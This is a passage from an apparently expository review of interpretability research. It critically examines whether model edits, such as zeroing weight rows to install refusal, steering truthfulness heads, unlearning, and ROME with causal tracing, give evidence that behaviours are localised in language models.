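| Hate speech | 82.4 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 12.4 | 38.4 |
| Crime | 90.8 | 83.8 | 94.8 | 8.0 | 29.8 |
| Sexual content | 48.6 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Medical advice | 74.2 | 57.6 | 79.8 | 2.6 | 12.0 |
| Legal advice | 48.0 | 54.0 | 38.2 | 3.6 | 6.6 |

For hate speech and crime, the three attribution-based selectors raise the refusal rate above 80%. The edited models still answer at least 92% of the benign prompts, and their perplexity rises by only 2 to 4 points. MeanActivation, which picks rows with large outputs, makes the model refuse hate speech far less often than before. Eswar and colleagues suggest that it selects some rows that promote refusal. They tuned the random selector separately under the same limits, but could vary only the number of rows, since it uses no penalty.

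LRP's results for medical and legal advice are less impressive than they look, because it had to zero 10% of all rows to reach them. This raised perplexity to 40 and 50, and the edited models could no longer solve any problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions on which the unedited model scores 51.0%. Eswar and colleagues blame the topics rather than the selector, arguing that fewer rows distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones. But IG zeroed only 1% of rows for the same topics and reached 57.6% and 54.0% at a perplexity of 13, so the choice of selector clearly matters. The IG edits also caused more refusals of benign prompts (9.0% and 9.6%) and a large drop in GSM8K accuracy.

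Refusal also rose in the other models. IG made LLaMA-3.2-3B refuse 98.0% of the crime prompts, up from 29.4%, and LRP made Qwen3-8B refuse 97.4%, up from 36.2%. IG beat LRP in nine of the ten comparisons on the two small LLaMA models, while the two larger models split evenly between them. Such edits therefore suffice fairly generally, although no single selector is best at finding them.

### Random rows at the same depths

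LRP might have found the right layers without finding the right rows within them. Eswar and colleagues tested this with three layer-matched random controls for each topic. They scored LRP's set again in the same run as the controls, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Topic | Rows zeroed | Refused, chosen rows | Refused, control average | Refused, best control | Reported gain (points) |
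|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% | 54.0 |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% | 66.2 |
| Sexual content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 45.5 |
| Medical advice | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 76.5 |
| Legal advice | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 55.5 |

The reported gain is the difference between the chosen rows and the control average. This is not the same as the amount of refusal that the edit installed. For hate speech, the unedited model already refuses 48.8% of the prompts, so the gain has two parts:

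81.4 − 27.4 = (81.4 − 48.8) + (48.8 − 27.4)

54.0 = 32.6 + 21.4

Zeroing the chosen rows raised refusal by 32.6 points. The other 21.4 points of the 54-point gap between chosen and random rows arose because zeroing random rows lowered refusal, so the full gap considerably overstates the strength of the edit. A rise of 32.6 points is still large, and none of the three controls raised refusal at all. For legal advice, the overstatement is trivial because the unedited refusal rate was only 2.4%.

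With three random sets, the rank p-value cannot fall below 0.25 for any one topic. The chosen rows ranked first of the four sets in all five topics. If the topics were independent and the chosen sets were no better than random ones, the probability of this would be (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. The topics are not independent, because all five tests use the same model and selector, and LRP picks many of the same rows for hate speech and crime. Even so, the gaps are large and consistent enough that chance is a poor explanation.

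A more serious limit is that Eswar and colleagues ran the control for only one selector on one model, yet they claim in general terms that the effect depends on rows and not on depth. In their perplexity tests, layer-matched random rows did about as well as LRP's rows but much worse than IG's, so a control for one selector is weak evidence about another. They ran no layer-matched refusal control for IG, which produced the strongest refusal edits on the small LLaMA models.

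### Damage as a rival explanation

The control sets also differ from the chosen set in a way unrelated to refusal. LRP selects its rows with a penalty on those that matter for ordinary text, but the control rows are selected without this penalty. The control sets will therefore include more rows that matter for ordinary text, so zeroing a control set should do more general damage.

When the separate random selector zeroed 2% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows, perplexity rose to 32 and the GSM8K score fell to zero. Zeroing the 2% that LRP selected for hate speech did less damage, leaving perplexity at 13 and the GSM8K score at 29.2%. The layer-matched controls for hate speech and crime also zeroed 2% of rows, so they may have damaged the model more than the chosen edits did. This could explain why the controls lowered refusal on hate speech.

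The problem is probably much worse at 10%. The control rates of 0.3% and 0.5% for medical and legal advice may be the least informative results in the table, even though they look the cleanest. LRP's own edit, with the penalty, nearly ruins the model at this size. In the perplexity tests, removing a random 10% of rows raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity from 10.6 to more than 22,000, and a model in that state cannot write coherent sentences, including refusals.

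This is an inference, because Eswar and colleagues give only refusal rates for the layer-matched controls, not perplexities, and matching the depths may have softened the damage. They conclude that nearly all of the 76.8% refusal rate for medical advice comes from which rows LRP picked within each layer. That must be true in a sense, but the rows could matter because removing them promotes refusal or because removing them leaves the model just able to write. The refusal rates cannot distinguish these explanations. Random rows with the same low importance for ordinary text would be a better control.

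A near-zero rate also depends on how the judge scores nonsense. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of requests that a model might be expected to refuse, counts an answer as a refusal unless it contains substantial help with the request. A control that produced only nonsense would therefore have a refusal rate of 100%, whereas a classifier that looks for the language of refusal would probably put the rate close to zero.

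### The held-out benchmark

Both the margin and the classifier respond to the wording of refusals, so a model that had only learned to open with "Unfortunately" before answering the question might count as refusing on both measures. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but cite SORRY-Bench as evidence against it, because the edits also increase refusal on its prompts, which come from a different source. They describe this result as transfer to 45 unseen categories of harm.

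The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. The same classifier judged the SORRY-Bench answers, so a refusal-like opening could count as a refusal there too. The categories are also not all unseen. Unedited LLaMA-3.2-1B scores 20% in the medical advice rows and 59% in the crime rows, which makes sense only if each edit was tested on benchmark prompts about its own topic. Xie and colleagues wrote ten SORRY-Bench prompts per category, so the medical and legal scores probably rest on ten prompts each. The hate speech and crime scores rest on more, perhaps 50 and 190.

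The benchmark allows another comparison with random rows, but the random selector that chose them does not match LRP's depths and often zeroed fewer rows. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

| Model and topic | Unedited | Random | LRP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, hate speech | 52–54 | 76 | 88 | 98 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, hate speech | 70 | 58 | 90 | 96 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, hate speech | uncertain | 78 | 94 | 80 |
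| Qwen3-8B, hate speech | 86 | 78 | 100 | 98 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, crime | 59 | 71 | 68 | 84 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, crime | 72 | 72 | 72 | 87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, crime | uncertain | 84 | 86 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B, crime | 83 | 80 | 96 | 87 |

LRP's rows beat random rows in all four models on hate speech, but convincingly only in Qwen3-8B on crime. For crime in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model with the layer-matched control, LRP's rows reach 86% and random rows reach 84%, a difference of about four prompts, while IG's rows do worse than random.

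The meaning of these figures depends on how often LLaMA-3.1-8B refused before the edit. Eswar and colleagues state a single baseline of about 30% for this model, which is hard to believe for crime, given the other three models' rates of 59% to 83%. Lee and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 76.2% for the same model on 450 SORRY-Bench prompts covering all categories, and Xie and colleagues measured 78% for its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. The judging may have differed between these studies, so the figures are only a rough check.

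Either baseline weakens the claim. If it was 30%, zeroing random rows induced refusal on crime prompts almost as well as zeroing the rows LRP selected. If it was closer to 80%, neither edit changed much, and the crime prompts are poor evidence that the effect transfers. The higher baseline seems more likely to me, given these numbers.

### Evidence in favour of the chosen rows

Of Eswar and colleagues' three replies to such doubts, the most persuasive is that the edited models still work. After the rows LRP selects for hate speech or crime are zeroed, LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 13 and refuses fewer than 1% of the benign prompts, so its refusals do not come from a general collapse, and it does not refuse everything. However, the random edits do just as well on the benign prompts, which are an easy test because they are ordinary instructions that mostly have nothing to do with hate speech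 or crime.

Eswar and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates. For crime, the interval is 87.9% to 93.0% with LRP's rows and 26.0% to 34.0% with the random selector's. These intervals account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Another random set of rows could give a quite different rate. For hate speech, the best of the three controls reached 38.6%, while the other two averaged 21.8%. Even the same rows can give different rates from run to run. LRP's rows for legal advice produced 48.0% refusals in one run and 56.0% in another, although the model always wrote its most likely answer. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals leave out variation between runs and errors by the judge.

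Their remaining reply, on the search over settings, is that the reported rates are not isolated spikes, because neighbouring settings within the same limits give rates within about 10 to 20 points of them. The random selector's results also suggest that the search alone does not produce the refusals. Its reported rates come from its best setting too, but on the main test prompts it reached only 29.8% for crime, against 90.8% for LRP. It had fewer settings to choose from, but the 61-point gap is far larger than the search is likely to explain.

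The paper overstates the effect when it summarises it as a rise in refusal rate from 0.024 to more than 0.9, against controls at 0.003. No single topic shows all three figures. The 0.024 is the unedited rate for legal advice, the rates above 0.9 are for crime, and the 0.003 is the control rate for medical advice. For legal advice alone, the refusal rate rose from 0.024 to about 0.5.

On balance, the layer-matched control supports the claim that the effect of LRP's edits on hate speech and crime in LLaMA-3.1-8B depends on their location. The results for sexual content show the same pattern, though the edit is weaker. The medical and legal results add little evidence until someone measures how badly the controls damaged the model.

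### Over-refusal and lost arithmetic

Two further benchmarks help test behaviour specificity. OR-Bench-Hard tests a neighbouring behaviour, using 1,000 prompts that look harmful but are not, so a model should answer them. GSM8K tests an unrelated ability. The table shows the results on both for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Edit | Rows zeroed | Harmful prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | GSM8K accuracy |
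|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | depends on topic | about 30% | 51.0% |
| LRP, hate speech | 2% | 82.4% | 78% | 29.2% |
| LRP, crime | 2% | 90.8% | 88% | 18.8% |
| IG, hate speech | 0.5% | 84.4% | 81% | 23.6% |
| IG, crime | 0.5% | 83.8% | 66% | 17.1% |
| Random, hate speech | 1% | 38.4% | 46% | 7.7% |
| Random, crime | 0.5% | 29.8% | 46% | 1.0% |

After LRP's edit for crime, the model refuses 88% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and nearly the same share of the harmful ones. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of edit raises refusals of the harmless prompts from 60% to 100%. The edited models refuse almost anything that sounds dangerous, though not a request for vinegar recipes. This is expected from how the method chooses rows. The benign half of each pair is usually about a different subject, so the procedure does not select for rows that distinguish a harmful question about a dangerous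 subject from a harmless one.

The edits also made the model much worse at arithmetic. LRP's edit for crime cut GSM8K accuracy from 51.0% to 18.8%, even though perplexity hardly changed. The edited model refuses fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts, so refusals probably don't explain the drop. The selected rows evidently also contribute to mathematics, or to something mathematics needs, and the penalty for importance in ordinary text does not prevent this damage.

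The comparison with random rows is more favourable to LRP here. Zeroing 0.5% of rows at random left the model with 1.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while LRP zeroed four times as many rows and reduced accuracy less. LRP's rows therefore affect refusal more than random rows do and arithmetic less, which shows some behaviour specificity, but only relative to a very destructive alternative. LRP's edit still removes almost two thirds of the model's mathematical ability, so it has not isolated refusal.

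### Different rows, similar refusals

LRP and IG both install refusal, yet they mostly choose different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows from each method by dividing the number of rows on both lists by the number on at least one:

J = rows on both lists / rows on either list

J lies between 3% and 6% for every model and topic. The share of each list that also appears on the other is higher, at 2J/(1 + J), or about 6% to 11%, because the denominator of J counts both lists. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, each list has 13,763 rows, and roughly 1,100 to 1,500 of them appear on both. Two random lists would share about 138.

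The two methods also select rows at different depths. For hate speech in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows lie in the last third of the layers, while 40% of IG's lie in the first third. Zeroing random rows at LRP's depths fails to install refusal, so the layer-matched control shows that LRP's choice of rows matters. Zeroing IG's rows also installs refusal, though many of them lie at other depths, so LRP's rows are not the only ones that work.

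The overlap figures do not quite establish Eswar and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends on a redundant part of the network, where many sets of rows suffice. Both edits might depend on the thousand or more rows they share, while the other rows in each list do little. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would settle this. Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions were stricter in this respect, because two sets of neurons with no overlap could each produce the effect. The published edits also differ in size. For hate speech, LRP zeroed 2% of rows and IG only 0.5%, so comparing lists of equal length does not measure how much the edits themselves overlap.

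The rows also depend on the topic. In Qwen3-8B, J between LRP's top rows is 44.5% for hate speech and crime, and 28.7% for medical and legal advice, but at most 13% for a topic from one pair and a topic from the other. Eswar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model organises refusal by type of harm. It could equally reflect how the model handles the topics, since the prompts in each pair differ in topic too. They predict that a single edit built from both hate speech and crime prompts would make the model refuse both, but they don't test this.

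They propose a four-step protocol for future work on locating behaviours: report the edit's sufficiency, its specificity against layer-matched controls, how much it harms other abilities, and whether it works on other architectures. The protocol does not test necessity, and they state that their experiments do not demonstrate it. The attribution-based edits add refusals by weakening the model's tendency to comply. It is still unknown which rows the unedited model relies on when it refuses 48.8% of the hate speech prompts.

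## Truthfulness heads: random heads do as well once each gets its best edit

Eswar and colleagues could give the chosen and the random rows the same edit because there is only one way to zero a row. Researchers have to compute many other edits, such as a vector to add to an attention head's output, separately for each location. An edit at a random location may then fail because the location is wrong or because the edit is poor. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations for 16 heads that seemed to carry a model's truthfulness.

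### Sixteen heads and a fixed vector

The heads come from inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make language models answer more truthfully. Wang and Veitch rebuilt it on Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Each question has, on average, about three true and four false answers.

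ITI selects heads with *probes*. A probe is a small classifier, here a logistic regression, that receives the 128 numbers a head puts out at the end of a text and predicts whether the answer in the text was true. Wang and Veitch trained one probe per head and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. ITI then adds a fixed vector to each of these heads at every token the model writes:

new output = o + ασu

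Here o is the head's usual output, u is the difference between its average outputs on true and on false answers, σ measures how widely its outputs spread along u, and α is the strength, which the researcher sets.

Two language models, fine-tuned as judges, scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score is the product of these two scores. Truthfulness alone would be a poor measure, because a model that declined to comment on every question would never say anything false.

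Wang and Veitch compared the chosen heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, computing ITI's vectors for the random heads in the same way and trying a range of strengths. The chosen heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many random sets hardly affected truthfulness. With 16 random sets, a p-value based only on rank cannot fall below 1/17, or about 0.06, so theirs must come from a test that uses more than rank. The random heads apparently came from anywhere in the model, so depth could explain part of the gap. Most readers would still have taken this result as good evidence of location specificity.

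### Why the random heads had worse edits

ITI computes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. If a probe is accurate, the head's outputs on true and false answers are well separated, and the difference between their averages is a clear direction. If a probe is barely better than guessing, that difference may be mostly noise, which ITI then adds to the head. The comparison was therefore between good edits at the chosen heads and poor edits at the random ones. It showed that ITI's formula works better at the chosen heads, a result that depends on the formula as much as on the heads.

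For the control to be fair, researchers have to search equally hard for the best edit at each set of heads, including the random ones. Wang and Veitch did this by training the edit instead of computing it from averages.

They first arranged the data as preference pairs, each consisting of a question, a true answer and a false one. The training set had 6,560 pairs. For each pair, let π be the probability that the edited model gives an answer and π₀ the probability that the original model gives it. Their training method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the quantity

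g = log[π(true)/π₀(true)] − log[π(false)/π₀(false)]

and adjusts the edit to bring g close to a target of 1/(2τ). They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which give targets from 5 to 1. At a target of 5, the odds of the true answer over the false one should become e⁵, or about 148, times what they were before. Having a target stops the training from pushing these odds up without limit, which might spoil the model's answers in other ways.

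The edit itself is a *rank-one* change to the matrix W that mixes the outputs of a layer's 32 heads into the residual stream. Let o now be the outputs of all 32 heads placed end to end, 4,096 numbers in total. Training finds two lists of the same length, a and b, and replaces W with W + Wbaᵀ. Multiplying out gives

(W + Wbaᵀ)o = W(o + (a·o)b)

Changing the weights thus has the same effect as adding b to the heads' outputs with strength a·o. As in ITI, the edit adds a vector, but here the vector is learned and its strength varies from token to token. Wang and Veitch confine the edit to certain heads by setting b to zero for all the others.

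For example, suppose head 1 of a two-head layer outputs (2, 1), head 2 outputs (0, 3), and the edit may change only head 2. Let a = (1, 0, 0, 0.5) and b = (0, 0, 1, −1). The strength is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so head 2's output changes from (0, 3) to (3.5, −0.5). Head 1's output stays the same, although it contributed 2 of the 3.5 to the strength.

### Random heads catch up

As a benchmark, Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of edit in every layer, with no restriction on the heads. They call this fine-tuning the entire model, but it trains only 32 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, all of them in changes to the attention output matrices, in a model of about seven billion weights. Fuller fine-tuning might have done better.

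The benchmark edit did far better than ITI. Trained edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as the benchmark, but when Wang and Veitch trained edits at the random sets from the earlier comparison, those often did just as well. The result at the probed heads is therefore weaker evidence that they carry truthfulness than it looks on its own. Since the same random heads had failed with ITI, their earlier failure must have been due to ITI's vectors.

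Editing 16 heads might be enough to install almost any behaviour. To test this, Wang and Veitch drew 24 heads at random and trained an edit at each one alone. Five of the 24 matched the benchmark, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 213 of the 1,024 heads would work, but the sample is small and the 95% interval is roughly 95 to 415. If 213 is right, a random set of 16 heads has a 98% chance of including at least one working head, which would explain why the random sets did so well.

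These figures suggest that a successful edit at one head is weak evidence for localisation. If one head were responsible for truthfulness, and an edit there were certain to work, then finding that an edit works at some head would narrow the candidates only from 1,024 to about 213. For sets of 16 heads, a successful edit is almost no evidence, because nearly every set would pass. Wang and Veitch conclude that edits by themselves cannot provide evidence for localisation, whatever the behaviour. I would put it less absolutely, since the strength of the evidence depends on how often an equally well-trained edit succeeds elsewhere, and they measured this for one behaviour in one model. Their example does show that nobody can assume such edits rarely succeed elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned, in work on causal tracing of facts, that a successful edit does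 not show its location to be necessary or the best available.

Their results also don't show whether the unedited model uses the probed heads when it answers truthfully. A trained edit can produce the behaviour through a mechanism the unedited model doesn't use, much as switching on the toy network's idle unit D produced a refusal. Removing the probed heads would be a better test of whether the model relies on them.

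### How local a one-head edit is

Restricting b limits where the edit writes, but a can still draw on every head in the layer. An edit at a single head therefore trains 128 numbers for writing and 4,096 for setting the strength. If a neighbouring head carries a clear signal about truthfulness, the edit can use it even though the edited head has a poor probe. This makes it less surprising that five heads with poor probes worked, and it makes "a single head" a slightly misleading description of the edit.

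An edit also has more freedom when its heads are spread over more layers, because each layer with at least one selected head has its own list a to train. Sixteen heads drawn at random from the whole model fall in about 13 layers on average, so the random edits had about 13 lists. If the probed heads sit in fewer layers, their edits had less freedom, and the random sets had an advantage in the second comparison. Layer-matched random sets would remove this advantage. Wang and Veitch note that one could use a constant strength instead of a·o, but they preferred the flexible version because they considered it closer to the best possible edit.

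In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained one vector for each selected head. The model adds it at constant strength at every token, so the edit to one head doesn't depend on the other heads. They edited about 3% of the heads in three models, chosen at random, by ITI's probes, or by their own selector, which trains a scaling factor for each head and keeps the heads whose factors grow largest. The table gives accuracy at picking the one best answer to TruthfulQA questions from a list.

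| Model | Unedited | ITI vector, probed heads | Trained vector, random heads | Trained vector, probed heads | Trained vector, LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Training the vector matters much more than choosing the heads. Random heads with trained vectors beat probed heads with ITI's vectors by 13 to 26 points. But once every set has trained vectors, the probed heads still beat the random ones in all three models, by 1.5, 10.5 and 2.2 points. The two small gaps could easily be chance, since an accuracy near 55% on about 800 questions has a standard error of around 1.7 points. The 10.5-point gap, in Llama 2-7B, is too large to be chance of that kind, although another random set of heads might have narrowed it.

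Depth probably does not explain these gaps. Yin and colleagues also tried drawing equal numbers of random heads from every layer, and drawing more from the layers that seemed important, and both did worse than unrestricted draws. The advantage of probed heads reverses on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, where random heads did better in all three models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Veitch also found that the probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, though a smaller one than with ITI's vectors. These scores compare the probabilities a model gives to prewritten answers, so a model can prefer the true answer to the false one and still write neither. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads might matter for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, though they caution that their results do not establish this.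 Yin and colleagues had LoFiT's written answers judged but did not compare them with answers from random heads, so it is still unclear whether random heads with constant trained vectors would catch up on written answers.

### Choosing rows is also a search

These results do not carry over directly to row zeroing. A trained edit can write new values into a model, but zeroing only removes existing ones and leaves nothing to optimise once the researcher has picked the rows.

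However, picking the rows is itself a search, and potentially a very large one. Choosing 1% of the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B amounts to 1,376,256 yes-or-no decisions, of which 1% are yes. The *entropy* of one such decision, the average information it carries, is

H = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.081 bits

Multiplying the unrounded value by the number of rows gives about 111,000 bits, or roughly 2 to the power of 111,000 ways to choose the rows. Each of Wang and Veitch's single-head edits has 4,224 numbers, which take up about 68,000 bits at 16 bits each. By this count, choosing which rows to delete offers more freedom than training an edit at one head.

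Deleting weights can even produce an ability in a network that was never trained. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large image network with random weights contains a subnetwork that recognises photographs about as well as ResNet-34, a standard trained network. They searched for which weights to keep, without changing any of their values. The ability came from this search, so it would make little sense to say that the random network had stored it.

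Attribution explores almost none of this space. Choosing among the 36 settings that Eswar and colleagues tried takes only about 5 bits. But the attribution scores directly target the refusal margin, so the chosen rows benefited from a search and the random rows did not. A control with equal optimisation would exclude the chosen rows and run the same selector on the remaining rows in the same layers. If the second selection also installed refusal, the first would not be special, even though random rows had failed. This is quite possible, since two selectors that chose mostly different rows both worked.

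Besides giving each location equal effort, a fair comparison can match the strength of the edits' effects. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) scales each edit so that all of them promote the target concept equally strongly, then measures how much each one disturbs the model's predictions elsewhere. Where several locations can all produce the behaviour, this could reveal that some do so with less disturbance than others.

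### Does it help to know where knowledge is stored?

The same issue arises in practice in *unlearning*, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Many methods first look for the weights that store the knowledge and then train only those. The natural control is to run the same training on randomly chosen weights.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether localisation helps a model forget the answers to questions about invented authors. Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained 10% of the vectors that individual MLP neurons write into the residual stream, so that the model would forget a tenth of the questions. They chose the 10% with each of three localisation methods, and at random as a control. Each run's score combined how well the model forgot those answers with how well it kept the others,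 and higher is better. Random vectors scored 0.529 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 0.525 for the best localisation method, and 0.582 in OLMo2-7B, compared with 0.542.

To rule out the possibility that the localisation methods had found the wrong places, Lee, Hwang and colleagues planted the knowledge in a known location. They trained a model on the material to be kept, then taught it the material to be unlearned while updating only a random 10% of the vectors, so the new knowledge could enter only through those vectors. They then ran the unlearning either on the same vectors or on a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, the true location did better in 9 of 16 comparisons and the wrong one in 7, and no p-value was below 0.3. Five runs per setting could miss a small difference, but a large one is unlikely. This result goes further than Wang and Veitch's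 because it suggests that even when knowledge has a definite location, an edit elsewhere can remove it from the answers just as well.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found the true location more useful in *LACUNA*. They stored personal details of invented people in language models with 1 and 7 billion weights, using a separate random 5% of the eligible weights for each of six groups of people. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups. Their method OracleGrad trained only the exact weights that stored those three groups. After unlearning with OracleGrad, the smaller model still reproduced 1.6% of the tokens in the email addresses, compared with 17.7% after SimNPO, the strongest of three existing methods. OracleGrad did worse on phone numbers, with 6.3% compared with 1.7% for SimNPO.

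SimNPO achieved this with weight changes that had almost no relation to where the details were stored. Boglioni and colleagues measured how well the size and pattern of the changes distinguished the weights storing the details from other weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO scored 0.515 and OracleGrad 0.915. The difference mattered more when they fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten ones 200 times. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses but did no better than SimNPO on phone and licence numbers.

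OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from the other methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location. Running OracleGrad's objective on a random set of weights of the same size would isolate it. The design also favours localisation, because the details to be kept and the details to be forgotten were in different weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues had taught their model the material to be kept using all its weights, so the two kinds of knowledge were less separate. That difference may matter, because *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning methods fixed and found that unlearning did less damage to other knowledge in models with more separate representations.

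Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, likewise found that the choice of location affects how robust unlearning is. They compared components that strongly affect the model's output with the MLP layers where, on their analysis, the model looks up a fact. They expected the lookup layers to work better, because knowledge that still reaches the residual stream might affect the output by another route. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, reports that unlearning at components with a known role in recall was more robust to changes of question format and to relearning than unlearning without localisation. Two edits can therefore look equally successful in a model's immediate answers but differ in how easily the old behaviour returns. Wang and Veitch did not test for this difference in their work on truthfulness.

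## Factual recall: where facts are traced and where edits work

In the unlearning experiments above, researchers could choose which weights to plant knowledge in. Nobody knows the true location of facts that a model learns in ordinary training, so it has to be estimated. The best-known method is *causal tracing*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, together with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and used the success of the edits to support the locations that tracing had found.

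### Tracing one fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its internal states at every token and layer.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
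3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.

The tracing effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

effect = p(Seattle, with noise and the restored state) − p(Seattle, with noise)

If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover 0.461 of the 0.922 lost, or half. Repeating the third step for every token and layer gives a map of how much probability each restoration recovers. The map is blurred across layers because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in this example) to get a larger effect.

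A large effect shows that the restored state carries enough information about the Space Needle for the rest of the model to produce the answer. It does not show that the model would fail without that state. Restoring a part and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions, as they do for the image-reading heads discussed later. In Meng and colleagues' maps, the MLP blocks had their largest effects in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

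### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME edits the "down" matrix W of one MLP block, which it treats as a lookup table that turns a *key* into a *value*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a different kind of network, sets out the steps. The key k is the input that W receives at the last token of the subject. A search by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, then finds a value v that would make the model give the new answer if W produced it. Finally, ROME adds a rank-one matrix Δ to W so that

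(W + Δ)k ≈ v

Suppose W passes two numbers through unchanged, the key is (1, 0) and the desired value is (1, 3). Adding a Δ with the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0) changes the output for the key to (1, 3) and leaves the output for the input (0, 1) unchanged. Real inputs overlap more than these two, so ROME also uses statistics of typical inputs to limit how much the edit changes their outputs.

Meng and colleagues ran ROME at various layers and tokens to confirm that the MLP blocks they had traced store the facts. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Edits in the middle layers carried over best to reworded prompts and affected other subjects least. They concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

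This was a better test than a single successful edit because it compared locations. But it compared two averages, which could both peak in the middle layers for unrelated reasons. For example, the middle layers might be the easiest place to edit any fact, wherever the model stores it.

### Edit success, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and then ran ROME at nine layers. ROME searches for a new value at each layer, so every layer tested got an edit made for it, unlike in the first comparison of truthfulness heads.

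They measured success with a rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before)/(1 − p before)

At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the average score was 99%. It was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet for many facts the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, such as at layers 16 to 20. Within layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero.

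Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

The layer's predictive power (94.7%) probably comes mostly from the failures at layer 28, the last layer, since ROME scores above 96% at every other layer. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little for reworded prompts, where scores were further from the maximum. There, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, for a second model (GPT-2 XL), and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing states instead of restoring them.

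### Changing the editing problem

Replacing a fact with a falsehood is quite unlike tracing, which recovers a true answer from a noisy prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some closer to tracing. The table shows how much of the variance in success the layer explained, and how many percentage points tracing added, for ROME and for ordinary fine-tuning of five neighbouring layers. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

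| Editing problem | Goal | ROME: layer | ROME: tracing adds | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave under noise | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
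| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

Tracing was most informative for fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and target as tracing. Even there it added only about 3 points, and only with fine-tuning. Always editing the same early-to-middle layer would still force facts better than choosing the layer by tracing. The null result for erasure is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most with removing it.

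### Three things a successful edit leaves open

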